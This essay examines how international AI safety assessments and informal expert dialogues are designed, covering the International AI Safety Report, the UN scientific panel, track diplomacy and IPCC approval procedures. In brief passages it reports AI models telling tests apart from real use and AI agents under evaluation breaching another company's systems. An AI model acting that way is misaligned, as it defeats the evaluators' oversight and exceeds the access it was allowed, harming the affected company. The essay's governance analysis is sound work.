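# International scientific assessment of AI safety: how to design the panels, the expert dialogues and the links between them

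## Scientific assessments and expert dialogues: the basic ideas

An international scientific assessment of AI safety is a structured review of existing research on what AI systems can do, how they may fail or cause harm, and how to limit the damage. Experts from many countries write it to inform government decisions. The two main examples are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts. Alongside these assessments, scientists and policy specialists from rival states hold informal expert dialogues, which are private meetings where they do not represent their governments.

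Scientific assessments and expert dialogues both exist because governments that distrust one another have trouble agreeing on facts. Suppose Washington and Beijing were considering a common limit on a type of AI system. Each would have to believe that the danger was real and that the other side had not exaggerated it to slow a competitor down. A study by either government's own agency would not settle either doubt. There is also no body of undisputed facts to rely on. When the UN Panel released its first findings in July 2026, it described governments making decisions about AI under great uncertainty, from evidence that changes rapidly and often conflicts, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

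The usual argument for a joint review comes from climate policy. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, drew on that experience to call a shared, science-based picture of reality an important first step toward collective action. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University went further, arguing that technical consensus must come before any global commitment or declaration on AI harms. That claim is too strong, because the governments at Bletchley issued a declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023, before any joint assessment existed. States can agree that a problem deserves attention while the science is unsettled, but they need much stronger scientific agreement before they accept limits that require them to give something up.

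### What an assessment does

People who write an assessment collect the research on a question, judge how strong the evidence is, and record where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. They run no experiments of their own. The treatment of jobs in the second Safety Report is typical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think automation could cut employment and wages significantly. They added that early data showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A minister who reads this learns that the question is open and which numbers to watch.

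The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed, offered no confident view on many points because a scientific consensus on the risks was still forming. Such restraint can frustrate readers who want an answer.

Assessments also do not tell governments what to do. The UN Panel's job, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, is to provide analysis that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and Bengio's team makes no specific policy recommendations either. Governments that want different policies can still accept the same facts, but a panel that recommends a policy gives governments that oppose it a motive to attack its science. Findings can still imply that action is needed. The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, is that safeguards cannot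 keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, which implies that safeguards need work.

Scientific assessment differs from both original research and model testing. Original research produces new results, whereas an assessment can draw only on what researchers have already found and disclosed. Fournier-Tombs sees this as an advantage, since scientists anywhere can contribute work for a panel to review. In model testing, a developer or a government institute gives a single model a set of tasks, for instance to find out whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Assessors use the results as evidence and judge how far to trust them. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that they deserved only limited trust, because performance in tests before release did not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and it had become more common for models to distinguish tests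 from real use.

Since the 1950s, the UN has kept scientific assessment separate from regulation, which means setting and enforcing rules. The General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955 to evaluate the sources and effects of radiation. The committee sets no standards, but other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings to shape theirs. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this separation with preserving trust in the committee through nearly seven decades of geopolitical tension. Their explanation is plausible, but the history of one committee cannot show whether a body that both assessed and regulated would have kept that trust.

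### What an informal dialogue does

An assessment is based on what researchers have written, while a dialogue draws on what people will say only in private, such as which of their own side's claims they doubt, or what their government would never accept and why.

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" according to who is in the room. The United States Institute of Peace, or USIP, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, give matching definitions:

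- Track 1 is official diplomacy, in which governments deal with governments. The negotiations that Costa Rica and Spain led among UN member states over the terms of the UN Panel were Track 1.
- Track 1.5 mixes officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity, with experts from outside government. From 2004 to 2019 two American research organisations in turn ran a China-US dialogue on nuclear strategy that put think-tank experts and retired officials at a table with serving government and military officials.
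- Track 2 has no government participants. NTI has brought American and Russian specialists in nuclear policy and cybersecurity together to look for ways of protecting nuclear weapons from cyber threats.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese, Western and other scientists together in closed meetings that end in public statements. Talks can also change track. The negotiations that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track 2 and finished as Track 1.

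Privacy lets people speak more freely. Jennifer Staats of USIP explains that officials in Track 1.5 talks can go beyond their government's talking points and float a "trial balloon", an idea that nobody has to own if it fails. Track 2 participants usually know their government's position but do not have to defend it, and the absence of officials sometimes makes these talks even more open. Unofficial channels can also stay open after official talks collapse. However, nobody in the room can commit a state to anything, and Staats and her colleagues think such dialogues work best when participants carry what they learn back to officials. These claims call for some caution because USIP and NTI have both worked on dialogues of this kind, their examples are mostly successes, and private meetings that achieved nothing leave little trace.

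Many closed meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after a policy institute in London. Participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. A scientist may therefore go home and report that someone at the meeting doubted a laboratory's safety tests, but may not name the doubter or the doubter's employer, or disclose who else attended. Chatham House distinguishes the Rule from "off the record", though people often treat the two as synonyms, and it goes off the record when it considers the Rule too weak. The Rule protects names but lets participants repeat what was said, so if only one person present could have known a certain fact, repeating it identifies the speaker.

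### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A government can ignore an assessment for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how scientific information reaches people who have to act on it, using cases from water management, El Niño forecasting, farm research and fisheries. They concluded that the information has to meet three standards, and repeated the argument in a better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

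Credibility is whether the audience sees the information as scientifically sound. Most officials cannot check the science, so they judge by who took part, which organisations stand behind the work, and whether the process looked like science or lobbying. Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time for it. Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair, and as taking the audience's interests and circumstances into account. For governments, this includes whether the body is representative and entitled to speak at all.

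Each audience judges all three qualities for itself, so the same report may be accepted in London and rejected in Beijing. A report that is too weak on one of them fails even if it is strong on the other two. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s because its scientists had pursued questions that the parties to the biodiversity convention did not care about. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that the process lacked their scientists and their perspectives, even though the science was carefully reviewed.

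Designing a panel to do better on one standard can make it do worse on another. UNSCEAR's scientists protect their credibility by evaluating radiation and leaving policy to others, but this makes their work less relevant to governments. As Velasco and colleagues point out, the committee's mandate keeps it away from economic impacts, the benefits of technology and policy options, all of which a government deciding whether to build a reactor would want to know about. Working more closely with governments can make a panel more relevant, because officials can steer experts toward the questions that matter to them, but it can also make the panel less credible, because outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the answers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility as "a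 fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

Good design can sometimes avoid this trade-off. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of their overused aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do, while federal and university scientists did the modelling and kept it under peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser, each answerable to several of the parties, carried requests and results between them. Cash and colleagues judged that this arrangement did well enough on all three standards, but admitted that they had found no general formula. Farmers who share an aquifer are also a much easier audience than states that suspect each other of seeking military advantage.

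### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

The IPCC is the usual model for international scientific assessment, but it works in cycles of several years, and AI changes too fast for that. The UN Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At that rate, it grows roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports. The Safety Report of February 2026 drew on evidence published before December 2025, so its evidence was at least two months old when it came out.

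Companies also hold much of the evidence. Developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to compete with one another and, as Bengio and colleagues note, have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Climate science has powerful commercial opponents too, but anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere, whereas outside scientists can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer allows it.

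AI assessors also have a thinner published record than climate assessors, who can draw on decades of peer-reviewed work. The interim version of the Safety Report included sources without peer review because the field was moving so quickly. The quality of the evidence varies by subject. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on software vulnerabilities, but they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities.

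Military rivalry also gives armed forces strong reasons to hide what their systems can do. The United Nations confines the UN Panel to the non-military domain, so its members don't have to ask states for secrets. But this restriction also excludes some of the uses of AI that rival governments fear most.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. The UN Panel stressed the risk of waiting, warning, according to Xinhua, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

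Events in 2026 gave a partial example of this. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". People stopped the incident, so it does not refute the February judgement, but it provided some of the clearest evidence about the danger.

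No assessment can remove the dilemma, but assessors can ease it by marking gaps in the evidence and by looking ahead. The second Safety Report includes forecasts of AI capabilities and four scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Forecasts are weaker evidence than measurements, but a government that has to decide before measurements are available will rely on someone's forecast anyway.

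### Chronology

- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agree to support what becomes the Safety Report.
- September 2024: UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which provides for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- January 2025: Bengio's team publishes the first full Safety Report.
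- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which creates the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss its annual report.
- February 2026: The second Safety Report appears, and the General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's 40 members.
- 1 July 2026: The UN Panel releases its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.
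- 21 September 2026: The UN Panel issues its first thematic brief, a short report on a single subject, about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.
- 20 November 2026: The UN Innovation Network lists a further brief from the UN Panel, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

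## Choosing the scope and the number of bodies

The founders of an assessment have to decide what it will cover before anyone can pick authors or set deadlines. The scope affects which governments will care about the result, how fast the experts can work, and whether one body can do the whole job.

### What to cover

The narrowest option is to cover only advanced, general-purpose AI, meaning the most capable systems that can do many kinds of task, as the Safety Report did. A small team can cover this narrow scope in depth, and it suits governments whose main worry is the next generation of models. But as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, the Safety Report excluded recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already having large effects on societies. A country whose police use facial recognition,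 but which has no AI developers of its own, may learn little from such a report about the systems its citizens encounter.

Founders also have to choose whether to assess only AI's risks or its benefits as well. Many governments worry at least as much about missing out on AI as about being harmed by it. Pouget and colleagues put low-income countries in this group, along with China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. Ireland's representative among the government nominees who advised on the interim Safety Report recorded a brief dissent, calling the report's general tone "excessively negative". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that discussions of AI in India focus mainly on health, education and agriculture, though people there accept that safety matters too.

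These governments gain from a report that covers benefits. Covering them also makes analytical sense, because a government considering limits on a type of system needs to know what it would be giving up. Those who want attention on catastrophic risks lose out, since every chapter on crop yields takes time from the chapters on loss of control. Pouget and colleagues warned that countries such as Britain and the United States might think that others were diluting the discussion of risk.

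A panel can also leave out military AI, as the UN Panel does. That suits armed forces that want secrecy, but not states that fear a rival's military AI. Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, so a civilian assessment of cyber capabilities is useful to a defence ministry too. Excluding military AI from the panel's scope also doesn't keep it out of the politics. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first Global Dialogue in July 2026.

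### Two early proposals

In 2023, before any international assessment of advanced AI existed, two groups published designs for one and drew the boundary in different places.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would bring experts together to build scientific consensus. It would cover opportunities as well as risks. Its subjects might include AI's uses in sustainable development, the effect of regulation on innovation, the distribution of benefits, and capabilities with both civilian and military uses. Three other institutions would handle standard-setting, access to AI and original safety research.

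Ho and colleagues argued for the Commission mainly because some dangers may require international action before they materialise, and governments will find it hard to prepare while experts disagree about where the technology is heading. But they were not confident that it would work, because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. A recent IPCC assessment, by comparison, had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Ho and colleagues suggested that the Commission could encourage more research by holding conferences and publishing research agendas, and could write a common conceptual framework to connect scattered studies.

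Ho and colleagues also worried that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature discipline like climate science to act as a buffer against national interests. They concluded that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus at all, and that less formal advisory panels might cope better with the pace of change.

The second proposal, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), came out on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. It called for a panel that would deal with safety and security and leave everything else to other forums. The panel would regularly evaluate what AI could do, how fast it was improving and when it might reach particular milestones. It would also help develop benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing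 systems, where good ones did not exist. The IPCC inspired the idea, but the proposal did not include a step like the IPCC's, in which governments approve summaries. Its design principles called for as little political entanglement as possible.

Two of the seven proposers ran companies whose products the panel would assess. Dario Amodei headed Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, headed Inflection AI. A third, Eric Schmidt, was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, the political-risk analyst Ian Bremmer and the historian Philip Zelikow. Ho's group also had industry ties, since its eleven members included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Bengio was a member too.

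These ties are useful because company leaders know things about unreleased systems that nobody else does. Suleyman and colleagues wanted the panel to protect corporate intellectual property so that firms would share detailed information. They also called for freedom from commercial bias and for stable, independent funding, but deferred the question of who would provide it. A panel confined to safety and security would not have examined market concentration or copyright, where the same companies face awkward questions. Nothing in the proposal shows that this was a motive for the narrow scope, and the stated reason, that safety was the most urgent problem, is respectable. But a government that already distrusted American technology companies would have had grounds to ask who had chosen the scope.

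At Bletchley, governments chose a similarly narrow scope but a more modest design: a review of published research, chaired by an academic, with an initial one-year mandate.

### The case for two reports

By the summer of 2024, that review had produced its interim edition, and UN member states were negotiating over a panel of their own. In July, the Carnegie Endowment and the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University held a workshop on how these efforts should fit together, which led to the paper by Pouget and colleagues. Its 24 co-authors, who did not necessarily agree on every point, concluded that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks.

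An ideal report would come out at least once a year, cover every important subject, meet high scientific standards and persuade governments around the world. Each of these aims makes the others harder to meet. To persuade governments with different priorities, the report has to cover many subjects and include many participants, but that slows the work and creates more points on which it can stall. Even a report on advanced AI alone is hard to produce quickly.

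Scientific rigour usually means relying on peer-reviewed research, but in AI this would exclude much of the newest evidence. Authors who want to be up to date therefore have to check a wide range of material themselves. They also have to deal with companies that may decide what to share based on competitive and legal concerns.

A strong group of independent scientists could probably handle those technical problems. But governments are more likely to accept findings that their own officials helped draft. Involving officials slows the work again and can distort the findings, especially where the science is uncertain, as with the likelihood of future scenarios.

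Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two reports. The UN and its member states would produce a broad one, modelled on the IPCC, over a cycle of several years. It would cover benefits as well as risks, and separate working groups could keep it useful to countries at different stages of AI development. Pouget and colleagues thought the drafting itself would be valuable because participants would use what they learned in other negotiations and in domestic policy. They accepted that such a report would be slow to produce and less independent, and that it might be too ambitious, since later imitations of the IPCC had not gained the same traction.

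A separate body would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics from several countries would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. The academics could then include forecasts and scenarios that officials would otherwise fight over. Unlike the Safety Report of 2024, the body's work would have a permanent home and long-term funding.

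Drafting by governments does conflict with speed, since the IPCC's process typically takes five to seven years. The case against having one body produce both reports is weaker, because it rests on predictions about how the UN would perform. Pouget and colleagues conceded that the UN could conceivably run both, but they expected it to spread its resources too thinly, doubted that it could match the expertise of the British staff behind the Safety Report, and feared that the political report would compromise the independent one. A well-funded UN secretariat could prove these predictions wrong. If there could be only one process, they thought a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

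### Who could host the annual report

The annual report would need an organisation to employ its staff and support its authors. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates, stressing that their scores were relative and reflected first impressions. They used "robustness" to mean the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
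|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. They have technical staff and good access to companies, and the British institute already supported the Safety Report. But they were new and unequally funded. In late 2024, Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the American one's at $10 million for 2024 and 2025. They also reported criticism that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. The institutes' network was a small group of friendly governments that did not include China.

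The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has long produced expert reports every year, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and has worked on AI for years. Its weakness is its reputation as a club of rich nations. China could not easily take part as an equal, and because the OECD's members decide by consensus, a disagreement among them could delay the work.

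The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation of scientific bodies from around the world, was the most independent of the three, but it often raises money project by project and might have less leverage with AI companies than a government would. The Council's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research is one example of how it could work. Scientists from the member countries do the research, and national delegates meet every two years to set the agenda. Pouget and colleagues thought this structure could adapt quickly to new developments, but that governments might feel less committed to the results. For instance, the committee's findings on climate change in Antarctica were robust, yet governments had been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

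None of the candidates scored "strong" on both competence and inclusiveness, and a report meant to convince rival states needs both. The network of institutes is now a less natural choice. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, which still do not include China, said they would focus even more on the science of testing AI.

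### Linking the reports without merging them

In this two-report design, the independent scientists would give the UN technical depth and get political standing in return. Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum of understanding in which the UN would formally request the scientists' annual report as an input to its own work. The two organisations could also give each other membership or observer status, hold joint events, perhaps at the international AI summits, and share some advisers, experts or staff.

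They also warn that the annual report would lose its speed if it had to wait for a UN process to finish, and that pressure to make its findings match the UN's would damage its independence. They add that the UN should not rely on the annual report as its only source on advanced AI, because states that took no part in that report might then reject both it and the UN's work.

A good outside report can influence the UN without any formal link. Pouget and colleagues gave the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it in its own work. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and economists writing about climate policy did not need access to trade secrets, as experts assessing AI safety might.

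### What governments built instead

Two processes exist in December 2026, as Pouget and colleagues recommended, but the UN one differs from their design. They wanted governments to write a report slowly, together with scientists, and warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might water down the material on risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving member states. The UN Panel is a purely scientific process, and it reports every year. Its 40 members published a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment.

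Opinion had already begun to move this way during the negotiations. In March 2025, the first draft of the UN resolution called for "timely and adaptive outputs" on opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts. That May, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper by Oxford researchers, based its recommendations on this wording.

The feared dilution of attention to risks has not happened so far. The preliminary report's central warning and the Panel's first thematic brief both concern risks from advanced AI. The effect on legitimacy is harder to judge. All 193 member states had a place at the first Global Dialogue, which Brookings says no international AI forum had offered before. But attendance does not show that governments accept the findings, and governments that discuss a finished report have invested less in it than those that helped to write it.

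The two reports overlap a good deal. The UN Panel organised its findings into seven domains, which Xinhua lists as:

- AI science and its likely course
- applications in society, including health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

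Much of the Safety Report overlaps with the UN Panel's work on capabilities, security, reliability and jobs. The Panel adds the benefits and the social questions that many governments found missing from the narrower report. This is close to the division of subjects that Pouget and colleagues had in mind, but the two bodies no longer differ in speed, because both now publish annually and issue shorter papers in between. The Safety Report was supposed to be the fast one, but its leaders Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding a "Key Update" because no single annual report could capture the pace of change.

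The Safety Report still has no permanent home. Britain agreed with the participating countries to provide the report's secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which named Bengio as chair for 2025. When the second edition came out in February 2026, Bengio was still chair and the secretariat was still at the British institute, according to a release carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. No decision on a new host or a third edition seems to have followed.

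Past editions have appeared around the international AI summits. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). An edition timed for it would come about sixteen months after the last and weeks after the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. Ministries with few AI specialists would then have to read two long assessments at almost the same time.

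### Would an "IPCC for AI" entrench one official view?

Some critics do not want any such body. Soon after Bletchley, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, promoted an extract from the Forbes article *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The article repeats criticisms that the IPCC's reports emphasise risks and play down uncertainty, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill its author teams with ideological allies. It argues that a similar panel for AI could give one contested view official status, and that the panel might later take on the role of approving advanced models before companies could sell them.

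That last fear has not come true, as neither the Safety Report's team nor the UN Panel has any power to regulate. The charge of pessimism is also disputed, and Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. The worry about groupthink deserves more weight, especially for AI, because AI researchers have less evidence against which to test a shared opinion than climate scientists do. Ho and colleagues noted that experts disagree even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. A panel that played down such a dispute would mislead its readers.

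One reply is that several bodies can check one another. If the Safety Report exaggerates a danger or misses one, the UN Panel may correct it, and governments can compare the two assessments. This works only if the two groups of experts reach their judgements separately.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel overlap at the top. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, with final control over its text, and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines. Several other people from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded, also contributed to the UN Panel's preliminary report, according to Mila. Both groups read largely the same published research. In February 2026, in a release carried by AAP, Bengio described the gap between technological progress and effective safeguards as a critical challenge, and five months later the UN Panel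 gave much the same warning. The warning may well be right, but a sceptical official in Beijing or Washington cannot treat the UN Panel's report as independent confirmation of the Safety Report.

Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and writes the UN report with its other members. The panel has members from all five UN regions, with backgrounds in business, civil society and government as well as research. Ressa, for example, has had a very different career from Bengio's. On subjects such as child safety or democracy, these members bring knowledge that a group of AI safety researchers would lack. They are probably least able to check Bengio's judgement on the most technical questions about advanced AI, where his scientific standing is highest. The two reports also overlap most on those questions.

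Shared leadership makes coordination easier. Pouget and colleagues themselves recommended overlapping experts, and the UN also has a representative on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). But having one person lead both efforts goes well beyond sharing a few advisers. Governments could keep most of the benefit by choosing different chairs when the current terms end and keeping some members in common. The two teams could also publish a list of their disagreements, with reasons. This would help ministers who have to decide between them, and if the list stayed empty year after year, critics of groupthink would have a stronger case.

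## Deciding how much governments may change the text

Governments can influence an assessment by choosing its subject or its leaders, but they control it most directly when they have the right to change or block its wording. The IPCC gives its member governments that right over its summaries. Designers of AI panels repeatedly refer to the IPCC's procedure, either as a model to copy or as one to avoid.

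### How the IPCC writes a report

The "panel" in the IPCC's name consists of 195 governments, which meet about twice a year. They elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the scientific work. Three working groups carry out that work, covering physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to limit climate change). Two co-chairs lead each group, and the authors work unpaid.

In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) lays down the following steps:

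1. A scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate the participants, and the bureau picks them. The governments then decide whether to have a report at all, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau put forward possible authors. The bureau of each working group chooses from these lists and may add other experts whose publications it knows. Each team should normally have at least two members from developing countries.
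3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it for six to eight weeks. Governments receive this draft for information only.
4. The authors revise the draft, and governments and experts review it together for at least eight weeks. Each government sends one combined set of comments. The authors then write the final draft in consultation with review editors, who may not have written any of the chapter themselves.
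5. The working group's co-chairs draft the Summary for Policymakers while the authors write the chapters. Governments comment on it in writing, then meet the authors and go through it line by line until they have approved every sentence.
6. Governments accept the full chapters as a whole, without discussing each line. The cover must state that they have accepted the report "but not approved in detail".

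Experts draft the text at every step. Even in the approval meeting, where delegates object and suggest amendments, the co-chairs and authors propose the new wording, which must stay consistent with the chapters. Governments' power comes from deciding whether there will be a report and from being able to withhold approval.

When governments accept the chapters, they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view (IPCC, 2018). After that, apart from minor edits, the authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the changes in writing. Although this rule lets a negotiated text alter a scientific one, the changes should be small because the summary may not contradict the facts in the chapters.

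Much of the negotiation is about which findings to include. In March 2023, governments spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of an assessment cycle. Much of the text came word for word from earlier IPCC reports, but delegates still went through it line by line because they had to agree on which findings were most important for policymakers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

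### When one government objects

Under the IPCC's governing principles, no single government has a formal veto. Members must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they explain their differing views and can ask to have them recorded. Scientific disagreements go into the report itself.

One determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Hughes studied what a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance could learn from the IPCC, and concludes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that the meeting has to accommodate every strong objection because it needs consensus. The report's authors may add a qualification or an example. If that does not satisfy the objector, the meeting may drop the passage to finish the rest.

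Some governments have much more of this power than others. Hughes reports that about 120 of the 195 governments attend the meetings, but only around 40 take an active part in decisions and approvals. Approval meetings often run late, and delegates whose travel the IPCC pays for have sometimes had to leave before the end. If a small country's only delegate has left, other governments may settle the wording of a paragraph about that country's coastline without it.

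Companies have also tried to influence the approval meetings. In 1995, observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to slow the meeting. Business and environmental groups had been able to intervene during line-by-line approval, but the IPCC restricted this after the incident. An AI panel that let governments approve its text would face a similar problem, since the companies it assessed would have a strong incentive to brief friendly delegations.

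### What approval does to the text

Critics of the IPCC often say that governments weaken its summaries. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) checked this in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They measured how the eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments (2007–2014) changed from the draft that governments received for comment to the final version.

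All eight summaries got longer, by between 17 and 53 percent. Politically sensitive passages often grew the most. In the fifth assessment, the text on global economic impacts grew from 113 to 259 words, and the text on the apparent slowdown in warming, which the press had covered heavily, grew from 54 to 128. Delegates who worried about a finding usually asked for more context and explanation.

Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the approval meeting, mostly in response to written comments from governments, and the other 288 came during the meeting. The earlier changes tended to improve clarity and scientific rigour, while more of the changes in the meeting made the text more relevant to policy, added examples or adjusted the emphasis.

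The process didn't consistently make the summaries easier or harder to read. On several measures they were about as readable as professionally edited summaries, such as the World Bank's, though they contained more jargon.

Two summaries fit the critics' account better. In the 2007 summary on impacts and the 2014 summary on mitigation, governments and authors deleted at least a third as many words as they added, a much higher proportion than in the other six. In the 2014 mitigation summary, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. A box on the level of warming that would count as dangerous disappeared from the 2014 Synthesis Report, though governments had approved a similar box in that year's summary on impacts after long discussion. Mach and colleagues think the way a chair runs the meeting helps explain such differences.

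This is the most detailed evidence available, but it comes from people who believed in the process. Christopher Field, one of the paper's four authors, had co-chaired the working group whose 886 changes the paper classified, and he called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. The word counts are objective, but deciding whether a change served "balance" or weakened a finding takes judgement. The comparison also starts with a draft written by people who knew governments would have to approve it, so it can't show what the drafters had already left out to avoid a fight.

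### The emissions figures that governments removed

The best-known deletion happened in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary. The draft had graphs of greenhouse gas emissions from countries grouped by region or income. Governments could not agree on them, and the final version lost three whole figures and ten panels, though the underlying report kept the data.

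The grouping of countries was sensitive because governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement, which they adopted the following year. The 1992 climate convention had put the main obligations on a fixed list of developed countries. Sorting countries by current income drew attention to fast-growing economies such as China, whose emissions had risen sharply, and could have supported the case for giving them new obligations.

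That July, researchers who had helped write the same IPCC report disagreed in the journal *Science* about what had gone wrong. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi argued that policymakers had lost information they needed, since any useful account of emissions has to group countries somehow. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha stressed that the choice of groups was political, even if every number in the graphs was correct.

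They also drew different lessons. If the deletion was plain censorship, the remedy is to keep governments further away from the text. According to Mach and colleagues, Dubash and his co-authors instead wanted scientists to keep producing summaries jointly with governments and to anticipate how each side will read a graph. The scientists could, for instance, have shown several groupings side by side.

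Both sides have a point, but a minister who read only the summary did not learn how emissions were divided between richer and poorer countries, which was one of the most important facts for the negotiations. An AI panel would meet the same problem as soon as it tried to group countries by computing power or by the number of advanced models their companies had built. A graph of these groups would be accurate, but it would also suggest which countries ought to accept limits first.

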